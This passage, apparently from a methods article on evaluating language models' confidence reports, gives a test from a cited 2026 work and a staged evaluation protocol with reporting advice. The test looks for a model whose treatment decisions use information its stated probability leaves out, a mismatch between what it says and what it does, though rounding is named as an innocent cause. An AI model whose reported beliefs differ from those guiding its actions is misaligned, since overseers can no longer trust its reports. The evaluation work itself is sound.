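even when the costs have no effect. If both standard deviations are 5 points, that is 4.4 points.

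*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which uses real outcomes. Among patients to whom a model gives the same probability of disease, those it chooses to treat should be no more likely to be ill than those it doesn't. If they are, the decisions used information that the reported probability left out. But rounding could also make a model fail the test. If it reports 30 percent both for patients at 26 percent and for patients at 34 percent, but treats mainly those at 34, the treated patients will be ill more often than the untreated ones.

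### A protocol for evaluators

The following plan is for an evaluation with 1,000 questions. The last column shows which steps have evidence from models and which rest mainly on surveys of people.

| Stage | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | On 200 similar questions with known answers, compare asking for a number at once with asking for reasoning first | Tested on models; the better choice depends on the task |
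| Pilot | Add some events with a known 50 percent chance and some the model can't judge, with and without a "don't know" option | Borrowed from surveys |
| Randomize | Vary the order of listed answers and any example numbers in the prompt | Borrowed from surveys |
| Randomize | Ask half the questions positively and half negatively | Wording effects tested on models; random assignment borrowed from surveys |
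| Main run | Put each question in a new conversation and leave out costs and payoffs | Tested on models |
| Ask twice | Repeat the same prompt for 200 randomly chosen questions | Tested on models |
| Ask twice | Ask those 200 questions with the opposite wording | Tested on models; the correction needs a pilot |
| Ask twice | Ask whether the number was exact, rounded or unsure, and allow a range | Borrowed from surveys |
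| Ask twice | Give the model a decision with stated costs | Tested on models |

The pilot comparison takes 400 calls, the main run 1,000 and the second questions 800, or 2,200 in total, plus the few extra pilot questions. An evaluator with less money should keep the repeats and the opposite wordings, because the repeats show how much of any mismatch between wordings is due to chance. If the sum *s* + *n* has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, 200 pairs are enough to estimate the average yes-saying bias to within about 1 point.

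The evaluator should publish the full prompts, the model version, the temperature and every raw answer, including refusals and any value the software filled in. A count of answers at each common value lets readers see the heaping. For token probabilities, Kim and Kang also recommend publishing the exact text that preceded the answer and the method of combining tokens. They advise reporting AUROC alongside ECE, with margins of error.

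The report should also state the rule for marking answers right or wrong. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer instead of accepting close variants, the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability changed by 0.181 under the question-only prompt. Finally, the evaluator should choose any correction using only the pilot data and publish the scores with and without the correction.
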